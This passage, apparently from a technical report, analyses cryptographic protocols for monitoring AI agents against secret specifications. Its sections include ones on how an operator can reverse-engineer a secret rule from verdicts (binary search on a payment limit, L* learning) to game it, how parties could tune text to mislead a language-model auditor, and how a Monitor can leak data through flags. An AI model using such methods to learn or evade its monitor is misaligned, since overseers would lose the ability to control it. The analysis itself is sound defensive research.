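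The gate-by-gate argument also requires the encryption to stay secure when the Monitor knows how the keys are related, a condition missing from the theorem. In the agent's circuit, μ feeds three incoming wires, two at G1 and one at G3. Let K be the label of μ that the Monitor does not have. In the open-specification protocol, K is the key at all three places, and security against chosen-plaintext attacks covers repeated use of one key. In the hidden-specification protocol, the three keys are different powers of K, and the Monitor knows the exponents. Security against chosen-plaintext attacks does not, in general, cover keys with a known relation.

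The prototype's encryption method suggests a way to close this gap. It hashes the two keys of a gate together and adds the result to the message. If the hash function behaves like a random function, related keys produce unrelated results.

### Which assumption protects which secret

Henzinger and colleagues say that hiding the wiring from the System relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption, but the steps of their protocol imply that the wiring stays hidden without it.

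In a group of prime order, every element except 1 generates the whole group, so gⱼ^tᵢ takes each value in the group exactly once as tᵢ runs through its q possible values. If tᵢ is random, the incoming base label vᵢ is equally likely to be any element, whichever gⱼ it came from. The Monitor picks a separate tᵢ for every incoming wire, so the whole list of incoming base labels is uniformly random for every possible wiring.

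In the example, the System receives 18 as the base label for the left input of G2. The table shows that any of the six outgoing wires could be its source:

| Outgoing wire | Base label | Exponent that gives 18 |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 18 | 1 |
| a | 4 | 3 |
| e | 16 | 7 |
| N1 | 9 | 10 |
| N2 | 13 | 4 |
| N3 | 2 | 6 |

The Monitor was equally likely to pick any of these exponents, so the 18 reveals nothing about the source. The same is true of the other nine incoming wires. All of the roughly 4.7 million possible wirings therefore remain exactly as likely as they were before setup, and no amount of computing power can change that. The only exception is when an outgoing base label equals 1, because every incoming base label made from it would also be 1. Each outgoing label has a 1/q probability of being 1, and the Monitor can draw again if it is.

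The DDH problem is to recognise g^ab given g^a and g^b. The System sees gⱼ and gⱼ^tᵢ but no other element raised to the same tᵢ, so it has nothing to compare gⱼ^tᵢ with.

In each round the Monitor receives one label for the bit a and one for the bit e. The System has raised both base labels to the same exponent if the bits are equal, and to different exponents if they differ. The Monitor knows both base labels, so deciding whether a = e is the problem in Naor and Reingold's lemma for n = 2. If it could solve this problem, it could also work out the bits themselves by comparing these labels with the label of μ, whose initial value it knows.

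DDH also keeps the Monitor from getting a second label for any wire. The labels in the open-specification protocol are all independent random strings, but in the hidden-specification protocol, the labels that stand for 1 on ordinary wires all contain the same exponent α₁. When a = 0 and e = 1, a Monitor that could turn e's label into a's label for 1 would have both labels of a, and could decrypt ciphertexts it should not be able to decrypt.

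The preprint applies the lemma to the views of both parties. This is necessary for the Monitor's view, but it isn't needed for the System's. Karimi's thesis applies it only to the System's view. For the Monitor's view, the thesis relies on the encryption and takes for granted that the Monitor has only one label per wire. Its bound on a judge's total advantage is

c · ℓ · ε_CPA + I · ε_DDH + ε_OT

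where ℓ is the number of rounds, I is the number of incoming wires, and each ε is an attacker's advantage against the encryption, DDH or the oblivious transfer. The DDH term in this formula covers the wiring, where it is unnecessary. The bound needs a different DDH term for the labels, which the preprint's argument can supply.

The secrets therefore have different kinds of protection:

| Secret | Party it is hidden from | What hides it |
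|---|---|---|
| The wiring of C | System | the random exponents tᵢ, without any assumption |
| The initial state μ[1] | System | the oblivious transfer, without any assumption in Bellare and Micali's version |
| The outputs σ and the later states | Monitor | DDH, the encryption and the oblivious transfer |

This matters if the secrets must stay secret for a long time. A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and so break DDH. A Monitor that had stored the messages could then read the operator's old outputs, but an operator that had stored the base labels would still learn nothing about the wiring. So the operator bears the long-term risk, even though keeping the specification secret mainly benefits the Monitor.

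### Who should choose the base labels

DDH offers no protection against someone who knows the exponents. The published protocol has the Monitor pick the outgoing base labels gⱼ at random, but does not specify how. According to Karimi's thesis, the prototype makes random group elements by raising 4 to a random exponent. These elements are uniformly random, but the Monitor's program also has the discrete logarithm of each gⱼ, the exponent kⱼ for which gⱼ = 4^kⱼ.

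With these exponents, the Monitor can read the System's outputs. When it receives a label gⱼ^α, it raises the label to the power 1/kⱼ, dividing modulo q. The result is 4^α, which depends only on α, so all the ordinary wires that carry the same bit in a round give the same result.

In round 1 of the example, μ = 0, a = 0 and e = 1. The System's exponents are still α₀ = 5 and α₁ = 7, and the Monitor calculates as follows:

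| Wire | Base label | Label the Monitor holds | 1/kⱼ modulo 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 18 = 4³ | 18⁵ = 3 | 4 | 3⁴ = 12 |
| a | 4 = 4¹ | 4⁵ = 12 | 1 | 12¹ = 12 |
| e | 16 = 4² | 16⁷ = 18 | 6 | 18⁶ = 8 |

The Monitor chose μ[1] = 0, so it knows that 12 stands for 0. It concludes that a = 0 and e = 1, which means that the agent sent an outside message without reading a record. From these bits it can compute the next state, repeat the calculation in round 2, and continue until it has read the whole trace. The calculation is quick even in a group of realistic size, because the Monitor already has the discrete logarithms and doesn't need to search for them.

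A semi-honest Monitor can do this without breaking any rule, because its view includes its own random bits and it is therefore allowed to use the exponents it drew. If the Monitor generates the base labels as the prototype does, the protocol does not meet its own definition of security. The theorem can hold only if the Monitor makes the base labels without learning their discrete logarithms. The prototype still serves its original purpose of measuring running times and message sizes.

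One simple repair is for the Monitor to pick a random number x and use gⱼ = x² modulo p as the base label. The Monitor then knows a square root of gⱼ but not its discrete logarithm. The root gives it no advantage, because anyone can easily compute square roots modulo a prime of this kind.

But the System cannot check which method the Monitor used, because both produce the same distribution of base labels. It would be safer for the System to choose the outgoing base labels itself, since the secrecy of its own data depends on them. The wiring would stay hidden even if the System knew all the discrete logarithms, because the incoming base labels are uniformly random for any choice of gⱼ other than 1. Similarly, the System already chooses the element h in the oblivious transfer, because a Monitor that knew the discrete logarithm of h could unmask both labels.

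This change would add one message to the setup. The System would send the outgoing base labels, and the Monitor would reply with the incoming ones. The Monitor should first check that every element it receives belongs to the group and is not 1. Otherwise, a dishonest System could send 1 as the base label of e, the Monitor would return 1 for every incoming wire connected to e, and the System would learn where the rule uses that bit. Alternatively, both sides could derive the outgoing base labels by hashing a public text and squaring the results, so that neither side knows the discrete logarithms.

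A second weakness in the prototype can expose the specification. The exponents come from a random number generator that takes its starting value, or seed, from the clock. Karimi notes that this generator is not cryptographically secure and that a production version would need another. The wiring stays hidden only if the System cannot predict the exponents tᵢ. If the seed were the time in whole seconds, an operator that knew the date of the setup would have 86,400 seeds to try. The correct seed would reproduce the outgoing base labels and reveal every tᵢ. The operator could then test each incoming base label against the outgoing ones and reconstruct the circuit.

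## The middle position: a secret specification checked against published limits

In the hidden-specification protocol, the operator cannot rule out that the flag copies one of the operator's private bits. The operator can prevent this without seeing the whole rule, as long as it knows that the rule stays within public limits that both sides have agreed on.

The trusted third party could give this assurance with one extra step. Before the first round, the Monitor hands over C and μ[1] as usual. The third party compares them with the published limits and tells the System only whether they comply. If they don't, monitoring does not start.

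The limits also determine how secret the rule remains. If every circuit meets them, they give the operator no protection, and if only one circuit does, the Monitor in effect publishes the rule by publishing the limits.

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes this arrangement for the US tax authority, which wants to hide how it selects people for audit. A public review board would decide how to certify the selection algorithm. It might restrict the keywords the algorithm may use, or have it run on sample cases to detect bias. Every audit would then come with a proof that a certified algorithm had made the decision. The paper also suggests that the Federal Reserve could prove to each bank that its secret stress test had passed a public certification. The Fed later chose to publish its models instead.

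### A commitment and a proof

To replace the third party in this extra step, the Monitor needs a cryptographic commitment, a string that it computes from its specification and publishes. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) explains that a commitment is hiding, so the string reveals nothing about the content, and binding, so the Monitor can later open it only to the content it started with.

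Frankle and colleagues recommend the Pedersen commitment where secrecy has to be perfect. Both sides agree on two elements g and h of a group of prime order. To commit to a number x, the Monitor picks a random r and publishes

g^x · h^r

To open the commitment, it reveals x and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Suppose g = 4 and h = 13 in the small group modulo 23, and the Monitor commits to a payment limit of 5 with r = 2. It publishes 4⁵ · 13² = 12 · 8 = 4. A limit of 3 with r = 1 would have given the same result, because 4³ · 13 = 18 · 13 = 4. For every other limit, some value of r also gives 4, so the operator learns nothing about the limit from the published value, even with unlimited computing power. The Monitor could cheat only by finding a second opening, which would require the exponent k for which h = g^k. Finding k is infeasible in a group of realistic size, as long as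 the Monitor did not choose h.

The Monitor can then add a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a specification that matches the commitment and meets the published limits. The proof reveals nothing else about the specification.

A dated commitment shows that the Monitor fixed its rule before it saw any outputs. If every operator receives the same commitment, they know they all face the same rule, and the proof shows that this rule belongs to the approved class. These guarantees fail if the Monitor commits to one circuit but runs the protocol with another, so the proof must also cover the messages the Monitor sends during setup.

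### Opening part of the circuit

Henzinger and colleagues' protocol includes no such proof, because a semi-honest Monitor could simply state that its rule complies. But a proof could be built on the protocol's setup messages, which contain a base label gⱼ for each outgoing wire and a base label vᵢ = gⱼ^tᵢ for each incoming wire. Suppose the System has chosen the gⱼ, so that the Monitor doesn't know their discrete logarithms. If the Monitor knew exponents linking the same vᵢ to two different gⱼ, it could compute the discrete logarithm of one gⱼ relative to the other, so it can know only one such exponent. Like a Pedersen commitment, the incoming base labels hide the wiring perfectly but bind the Monitor to it. The keys that the Monitor sends in the oblivious transfers bind it to μ[1] in the same way.

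The Monitor can prove something about its rule by opening part of this commitment. Suppose the published limit for the customer-service agent is that the flag may be 1 only in rounds when the agent sends an outside message (e = 1). This excludes a flag that copies a, the bit that shows when the agent reads a customer record. In the agent's circuit, G3 computes NAND(e, μ), and G5 computes the flag as NAND(G3, G3). The Monitor reveals three of its ten exponents: the one that connects e to G3 and the two that connect G3 to G5. If the base label of e is 16 and that of G3's left input is 6, the Monitor reveals the exponent 5, and the operator checks that 16⁵ = 6 modulo 23.

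The operator now knows that the flag equals "e AND something", but not what the second term is. Of the roughly 4.7 million possible wirings, 25,920 remain, so this assurance makes the rule easier to guess. It is also only partial, because a flag of the form "e AND a private bit" would still reveal that bit whenever the agent wrote to an outsider.

The Monitor can keep more of the wiring secret by using a zero-knowledge proof. For each incoming wire, it proves that it knows a matching exponent for one of several permitted sources, without revealing which one. For example, it could prove that no gate reads the bits that encode customers' names.

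Other limits are harder to prove. The limit on the flag can also be proved by checking all eight combinations of μ, a and e, but a system with a hundred bits of output and state would have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. In practice, the limits have to concern either features of the circuit that a proof can check gate by gate or the circuit's behaviour on a list of test cases. Bamberger and colleagues warn that if parties keep agreeing on new proofs, all the proofs must refer to the same hidden data, and together they may reveal more than either side intended.

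### Secret laws and sealed court orders

Cryptographers first developed these ideas for governments. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) considers agencies whose rules are classified. In its scheme, an agency keeps its records on a blockchain in a form that hides their contents, and attaches short proofs that the records comply with the law. Anyone can verify the proofs without seeing the records or the law, and nobody can back-date an entry.

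Such a proof shows that the agency followed some fixed rule, which may still be a bad one. *Secret Law* (2018) lists preventing circumvention among the reasons for secrecy, but objects that secret laws threaten individual liberty, thwart democratic accountability and undermine the separation of powers. Proofs of compliance don't answer these objections. Published limits partly do, because the public can at least debate the limits.

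Frankle and colleagues' design deals with court orders that let US police obtain people's data from technology companies. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders so that suspects don't learn of them, and courts then forget to unseal many. Abuse can also go unnoticed. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

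In the design, everyone posts to a public ledger to which they can add entries but from which they can delete nothing:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.

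An agency with a forged order could not produce the proof, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment. When the seal expires, the public can demand that the court open the order and check that it is the original. If even linking a request to an order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of the past month's orders without showing which.

A Monitor could use such a ledger to commit to its specification at the start, then open the commitment when it retires the specification. The operator, which knows its own outputs, could then recompute every flag and find out whether the Monitor had stopped its agent without cause. The operator could therefore contest a secret specification, but only after it had been retired.

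Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make the ledger match reality. Their design relies on judges to post their orders, and an agency and a company could collude to exchange data without posting anything. A court would then have to notice the missing entries when the data was presented as evidence.

### Apple's blinded list

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan that would have put a secret specification on its customers' phones. Each phone would have compared photos with a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage (Apple, 2021, *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*). In the terms used so far, the phone was the System, Apple was the Monitor and the list was the specification.

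The comparison used hashes, short codes that stay the same when someone resizes or crops an image. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, set out the cryptography, which uses the same reasoning by Naor and Reingold as the hidden-specification protocol. Write T for the group element that belongs to an image's hash. Apple picks a secret exponent α, publishes L = g^α and puts P = T^α on the list for each illegal image. Without α, nobody can tell which image an entry stands for. For each photo, the phone takes the entry P from the place in the list where the photo's hash would be, picks random exponents β and γ, and computes

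Q = T^β · g^γ

S = P^β · L^γ

The device encrypts its information about the photo with a key derived from S, and sends the result to Apple with Q. Apple computes Q^α. If the photo is on the list, then P = T^α, so Q^α = S and Apple can derive the key. If it isn't, S is a random element unrelated to Q, and Apple can't decrypt the message.

A further layer of encryption would have kept the matching images unreadable until an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 images. Apple's staff would then have looked at low-resolution copies of those images before reporting anyone. In a test on 100 million other photographs, Apple found three false matches.

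The phone never learned whether a photo had matched. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that otherwise a user could add test images and see whether the number of matches changed, which would reveal the contents of the list. A Monitor that outputs "terminate" has the same problem, because its output can reveal what is in the secret specification.

Apple promised to publish a root hash, a short fingerprint of the whole encrypted list, and each phone would display the root hash of its own copy, so users could confirm that they all had the same list. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) calls this requirement input consistency and points out that it is easy to meet when the server's first message is public and identical for everyone.

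Neither they nor Apple could check what the list contained. In the United States, only one non-governmental organisation may legally hold such images, so Apple had to accept the hashes it received. Apple assumed in its threat model that other images might get onto the list by mistake or through coercion, so it planned to use only hashes submitted by at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions. An auditor could visit Apple and confirm that it had combined and encrypted the submissions correctly.

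These measures would have made abuse harder, but two governments acting together could still have supplied the same extra hashes. Apple's reviewers would then have been the only remaining safeguard, although Apple had promised that users would not need to trust the company. The cryptography would not have helped, because Bhowmick and colleagues promise only that a malicious server learns nothing about a user's photos beyond the matches with the list it used. If that list had included a picture of a protest banner, the protocol would have identified the people who stored the picture while still meeting its definition of security.

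New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that the plan created a framework for mass surveillance around the world. Its Open Technology Institute joined more than 90 other civil society organisations in urging Apple to abandon the plan. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

### Letting the public check the list

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, divide the criticisms of such systems into distrust of the list and distrust of the software. They designed efficient protocols for three kinds of public check, which work with existing matching systems:

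- Outside groups certify that they approve the list.
- The service proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list.
- Users eventually learn if one of their photos has produced a false match.

To prove that a lawful image is not on Apple's list, the service can take the element T that belongs to the image and publish T^α, with a zero-knowledge proof that the exponent is the same as in L = g^α. Anyone can then search the list for T^α. If T^α isn't there, the image isn't on the list, and the search reveals nothing about the other entries. A civil liberties group could demand such proofs for well-known protest images. But the group would have to think of the right images, and a government looking for dissidents could choose a picture that few people have seen.

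Certification has a different weakness, because the public has to trust the certifiers instead of the service. Certification is still an improvement if the certifiers have different interests and a bad entry would need approval from all of them. Notification gives wrongly matched users a chance to complain, but only after the service has seen their data. Scheffler and colleagues think technology alone cannot fully resolve either kind of distrust.

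A Monitor could offer an operator similar proofs. The operator would submit harmless traces, such as the trace of an agent that reads records all day and writes to nobody, and the Monitor would prove that its committed circuit doesn't flag them. They would have to limit the number of requests. The example's agent has only 81 possible traces of four rounds, so an operator that could test them all would learn exactly how the rule treats the first four rounds.

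### A language model as the third party

So far, both the rule and the limits have had to be precise enough for a circuit or a mathematical proof, but many of the rules people want for AI are not that precise. For example, an AI company might promise its customers that it will search their conversations only for attempts to build biological weapons. No known circuit of manageable size can decide whether a secret instruction complies with that promise.

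Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose giving such questions to a machine learning model that both sides trust. They call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. It has to meet three conditions:

- The model keeps no memory of the data it has seen.
- Fixed rules, which the parties can verify, control what goes in and what comes out.
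- The model is capable of the task and behaves as the parties expect.

One example is a regulator that wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely. The regulator and the business agree on a model and a prompt. The model reads the business's code and may answer only "YES" or "NO". Since both sides know the prompt, it is an open specification in ordinary language.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, since nobody can prove that a model has understood an imprecise question correctly. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, on a graph-colouring puzzle, and its verdicts were right only 35% of the time. It did better when it wrote a program to check the answer, and models have improved enormously since then. Capability is now a smaller worry than the risk that someone could manipulate the model or observe it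 at work.

To keep the operator of the computer from observing it, the parties can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain that software outside the region, including the operating system, cannot read or change what is inside. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program it is running there, through a procedure called remote attestation. The outsider sends a fresh random number, the nonce, and the processor replies with

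σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hardware protects the signing key. The outsider computes the hash of the program it expects and checks the signature. Changing the program would change the hash, and replaying an old reply would give the wrong nonce.

This comes close to building the trusted third party as a machine. Both sides send it their encrypted secrets, and they know in advance what it will do with them. But they have to trust the manufacturer of the processor, and attackers can sometimes infer secrets from the time or power a computation takes. Duddu and He leave such attacks out of their analysis. They chose this hardware because cryptographic methods of running a language model on private data take hundreds of seconds per token.

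Duddu and He also built the first working version of Shumailov and colleagues' idea. They found that a sealed-off model can still leak private data by repeating or paraphrasing it in its answers, so they trained the model to resist requests for such data and added a filter that rewrites suspicious answers. These precautions matter less if the model can only answer with a single bit.

### An auditor in a box

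In 2026 a group of developers released an open-source prototype that checks a secret instruction against a published policy in this way. Their auditor in a box is an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and examine, running inside a trusted execution environment.

One intended use is monitoring AI companies' customers, with the company as the Monitor. Some customers insist that the company keep no record of their conversations. The company can then check only one query at a time, and will miss a dangerous request split into innocent-looking parts. With the auditor, the company would store the conversations in encrypted form, and only the box would hold the key.

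Both sides sign a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the permitted outputs. In the developers' example, the plan has three stages:

1. The company submits its monitoring prompt, and a language model compares it with the published monitoring policy. If the prompt goes beyond the policy, for example by asking about political views, the run stops.
2. The model applies the approved prompt to the customer's messages.
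3. A filter checks the result for personal information and for compliance with the policy before the company sees it.

The customer never has to see the prompt. The plan can also limit each run's output to one bit, and ordinary program code can enforce this limit whatever the model does.

However, a model checks the prompt, and its judgement is not a proof. The developers worry that a monitored party could practise on its own copy of the open-weight model until it found text that reliably misled the model. The company could do the same with its prompt, looking for wording that passes the check but searches for something else. Keeping the prompt secret makes it harder for the customer to mislead the model, because the customer cannot practise against the exact prompt.

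The model will sometimes flag an innocent customer, so the developers added an appeals process. They argue that there is always some evidence that would clear a wrongly flagged customer. Within a set time, the customer can submit more context or propose a further question whose answer would settle the case, and the box evaluates it under prompts that both sides have signed. A public ledger records every rejected query and every appeal, so there is a record if a dishonest customer keeps changing the evidence until an appeal succeeds.

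Appeals are harder when the prompt is secret, because a customer who doesn't know what the model checks for can hardly know which evidence would help. Any explanation also reveals part of the specification. When an appeal succeeds, the model writes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name", which the ledger releases along with the verdict. The one-bit limit on the verdict doesn't cover this summary.

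The developers explicitly assume that the hardware and its attestation are sound and that the model classifies ordinary inputs faithfully. They also expect both sides to try to exploit the system but to avoid being caught. They think two acquaintances might accept a rented cloud server as the box, but the United States and China would have to examine the hardware much more carefully.

A commenter on the design suggested replacing the open-weight model with a private one, which would be harder to practise against. But if only the regulator trusted that model, it could leak information through false alarms. For instance, it might falsely report an offence whenever it detected a particular training technique. The accusation would fail on appeal, but by then the regulator would know about the technique. To prevent this, the commenter proposed a majority vote of five models from auditors in five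 countries, so that at least three auditors would have to collude.

The same commenter objected that tampering is too easy when the parties submit their own data, and proposed letting the box query a data centre directly. That would prevent some false reports, but the box would still depend on what the data centre's systems returned.

The box also cannot show what happens outside it. A company could run the agreed prompt in the box and a forbidden one on an unencrypted copy of the conversations. For audits of AI companies, the developers therefore want an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models independently, to have periodic access to a company's systems. On each visit, the evaluator would check that the automated audits were still connected to the systems in use and look for new questions to run in the box.

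## How much the verdicts give away about the specification and the data

A monitoring protocol can meet every security definition and still let the operator work out a hidden specification, or let the Monitor read private data one bit at a time. The definitions compare a party's real view with a simulated one made from the verdicts, so they limit only what the protocol reveals beyond the verdicts. How much the verdicts themselves reveal depends on how many each side sees and which specification the Monitor has chosen.

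### Counting the bits

Suppose the operator sees a verdict in every round, and monitoring continues after an alarm (a flag of 1). Over ℓ rounds, there are at most 2^ℓ possible sequences of verdicts. The operator can therefore sort the specifications it considers possible into at most 2^ℓ groups, so it learns at most ℓ bits of information about the specification. This limit holds even if the operator chooses each output based on the earlier verdicts.

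If monitoring stops at the first alarm, there are ℓ + 1 possible outcomes, because the alarm comes in one of the ℓ rounds or not at all. The operator then learns at most log₂(ℓ + 1) bits on average, or about 10 bits for 1,000 rounds. It can prepare one guess for each outcome, so its overall chance of guessing the specification rises by at most a factor of ℓ + 1. The same limits apply if monitoring continues but the flag stays at 1 after a breach.

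Restarts weaken this protection quickly. Suppose a rule raises the flag when a payment exceeds a secret 16-bit limit, between 0 and 65,535, and the Monitor resumes after each alarm with the same limit. The operator has its agent pay 32,768. An alarm means the limit is below 32,768, and silence means it is at least that high, so either verdict rules out half of the values. Each later payment halves the rest, and after 16 verdicts only one value remains. If the limit is 1,000, ten of the 16 payments raise an alarm. The operator doesn't have to report anything false, because the agent can make real payments between accounts that the company owns.

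An operator that can risk only a few alarms needs more payments to find the limit. With one alarm, it has to start at the lowest amount and raise it by one each time. With two, it can raise the amount in large steps until the first alarm and then search the last step one value at a time. In general, t payments with at most k alarms can distinguish C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k) possible limits, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i payments out of t.

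| Alarms the operator can afford | Payments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65,535 |
| 2 | 362 |
| 3 | 74 |
| 4 | 36 |
| 16 | 16 |

A company that runs many agents under the same limit can also spread the alarms among them, so the Monitor would have to count alarms per specification rather than per agent.

Other secrets of the same length are much harder to find. If the rule flags payments to one suspect account with a secret 16-bit number, each payment tests only one number, so the operator may need 65,535 payments to find it. Real account numbers are even longer. The operator can find a secret limit quickly by choosing payments that make both verdicts equally likely, but a rule about one account returns 0 almost every time.

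### Learning a whole specification

A specification with a finite memory is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a trace. Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that a learner can identify any such machine in polynomial time if a teacher answers two kinds of question. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) describes the algorithm, L\*. In a membership query, the learner picks a trace and asks whether it satisfies the specification. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a machine, and the teacher either confirms that it matches the specification or returns a trace that the machine classifies wrongly.

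An operator that sees the verdicts can make membership queries by running a trace and waiting for the answer. The Monitor must restart before the operator can try a second trace from the beginning. The operator cannot make equivalence queries, because the Monitor never confirms a guess about the specification.

L\* rests on a simple comparison: two histories have led the machine into different states if the same continuation produces different verdicts. Suppose the Monitor has just stopped the customer-service agent for writing to an outsider. The operator doesn't know why, but it suspects that sending is a useful continuation to test. With one action per round and a restart after each run, five short runs are enough:

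| Test run | Last verdict | What the operator concludes |
|---|---|---|
| send, send | 0 | sending leaves the rule in its first state |
| nothing, send | 0 | doing nothing leaves it there too |
| read, send | 1 | reading moves the rule to a second state |
| read, read, send | 1 | another read leaves it in the second state |
| read, nothing, send | 1 | doing nothing leaves it there too |

The operator knows from the setup that the specification has one bit of memory and therefore at most two states. It has used the runs to find both states and every move between them that matters before an alarm. So after 12 rounds and three alarms, the operator knows the rule with certainty, without an equivalence query.

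This is certain only because the size of the memory is known. In *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues (2022) designed a protocol in which a server checks a client's encrypted data, such as blood glucose readings, against a secret rule, and only the client learns the verdicts. They argue that the client cannot identify the rule, because a finite number of verdicts cannot determine an automaton of unknown size. This is true, but the secrecy is weak, because a client that cannot rule out a change in the specification after a million rounds might still predict every verdict until then. The argument also doesn't apply to Henzinger and colleagues' hidden-specification protocol, in which the System knows both the number of gates and the number of state bits.

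Large specifications are safer, because the running time of L\* grows with the number of states. Karimi's thesis includes a test specification for the locks of a parallel program that would need at least 2³⁰⁰ states, far too many for L\*. But the rule is only that no lock may receive the same command twice in a row. An operator that guessed this form could test it on a few locks and assume the others follow the same pattern.

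Some small specifications are also hard to learn. For example, a rule might raise an alarm only if the agent's first 40 actions match one secret sequence. This rule needs about 40 states, which fit into six bits of memory, but with two possible actions per round, the operator might have to try 2⁴⁰ sequences, about a trillion.

The operator can run its agent as usual and check whether a guessed rule predicts the verdicts, though this gives less certainty than equivalence queries. Angluin (1987) compares equivalence queries with learning from random examples in *Queries and Concept Learning*. If the guessed rule were wrong on at least 1% of ordinary traces, it would have a less than 5% chance of correctly predicting the verdicts on all of 300 independent ordinary traces.

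An operator may need even less than that to game a rule. Suppose it wants to know whether its agent can put a customer record into a shared document that outsiders can open. It can find out with one test run, however complicated the rest of the specification is.

### A specification that copies the data

The same counts limit what the Monitor can learn about the trace to ℓ bits if it receives a verdict every round, or log₂(ℓ + 1) bits if monitoring stops at the first alarm. How much it learns within that limit depends on the specification, which the Monitor chooses. With an ordinary rule that a well-behaved agent breaks in one round out of 1,000, a verdict carries about 0.01 bits on average, because the Monitor can nearly always predict it. But a verdict can carry a full bit if the Monitor chooses a specification that simply copies a private bit of the trace.

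In the agent example, the Monitor could choose a circuit with

flag = a

so that the flag reports every round in which the agent reads a customer record. For the earlier run of four rounds, the verdicts would be 0, 1, 0 and 0 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Two NAND gates can copy the bit, and the Monitor can use the other three for the next state and for padding. The operator would see the same five gates and one bit of memory as before. The security definition allows this, because it protects every circuit equally.

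With more memory, the Monitor could collect data that doesn't fit into one bit. For example, its circuit could store the amount of the first payment and release it through the flag over the next 16 rounds. Stopping at the first alarm wouldn't fully prevent this, because a circuit could take a number between 1 and 999 from the first output and raise the flag that many rounds later. The timing of the alarm would reveal the number, about 10 bits, and the operator would see only an alarm without an obvious cause.

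If the specification is public, the operator can find the copied bit in the circuit and refuse to take part. An operator facing a secret specification can learn about the copying only from the verdicts, and only if the Monitor shares them. If it received an alarm after every read, it would soon suspect that the flag was copying that bit.

Protecting the operator's data conflicts with keeping the specification secret. Each verdict the operator sees helps it detect a specification designed to spy on its data, but also helps it learn a legitimate one. If the Monitor keeps the verdicts to itself, the specification stays secret, but the operator loses its only evidence of how the Monitor is using its data. Proofs that the specification stays within published limits ease this conflict because they can rule out some forms of copying without revealing the whole specification.

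### Fewer or later verdicts

For a run of 1,000 rounds, the different ways of sharing verdicts set these upper limits:

| Arrangement | Bits the operator can learn about the specification | Bits the Monitor can learn about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see every verdict | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both sides see the verdicts until the first alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Only the Monitor sees the verdicts | 0 | 1,000 |
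| Both sides see one verdict per 100 rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Only the Monitor sees one verdict per 100 rounds | 0 | 10 |

Karimi and colleagues chose the arrangement in the second row for their protocol with several monitoring computers. Both sides learn the flag, and the protocol ends at the first violation. The limit of 10 bits holds only if the Monitor doesn't repeatedly restart the agent under the same specification.

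Hiding the verdicts from the operator best protects the specification, but the zeros in the table hold only until the Monitor acts on a verdict. A warning letter or a fine would reveal the verdict just as a shutdown would.

Delaying the verdicts gives limited protection. Suppose the Monitor checks payments against the secret 16-bit limit and returns the individual verdicts after every 100 rounds. The operator can no longer choose each payment based on the last verdict, but it can space 100 payments evenly to divide the possible limits into 101 ranges. It then spaces the next 100 payments within the range that contains the limit. The operator finds the limit within three batches, or 300 rounds, because 101³ is more than the 65,536 possible limits.

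If the Monitor instead returns a single verdict for each batch of 100 rounds, the operator learns at most one bit per batch, and the search takes 16 batches, or 1,600 rounds. Some protocols already do this to save computation. One of Banno and colleagues' two algorithms produces one verdict for every B encrypted inputs, and *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) updates its result only every B steps.

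The operator could enforce batching itself with a small change to Henzinger and colleagues' protocols. If the System sent the two marked flag labels only in every hundredth round, the Monitor would still carry the state forward but could read only ten flags in 1,000 rounds. The specification would need a state bit that stays set after a breach until the next reading. The limit of ten flags would hold for every hidden circuit, including one that copies data, because the Monitor cannot read a flag without the marked labels.

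The drawback is slower detection. An agent that makes one tool call per round could make 99 more calls after a breach before the Monitor detected it. That delay may be acceptable when auditing how a company handles customer records, but not when monitoring an agent that can empty a bank account.

A cap also limits only the number of bits, not their content. Ten bits are enough to show whether an agent read a customer record in each of ten periods. If the cap applies to each run separately, the total can keep growing, and one bit from each weekly run adds up to 52 bits a year.

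### Changing the specification

The Monitor can replace its specification before the operator has learned it. If it draws a new 16-bit payment limit every ten rounds, the operator obtains at most ten bits about each limit. Even if every verdict halves the number of possible values, 64 remain after ten rounds, and the operator has to start again with the next limit.

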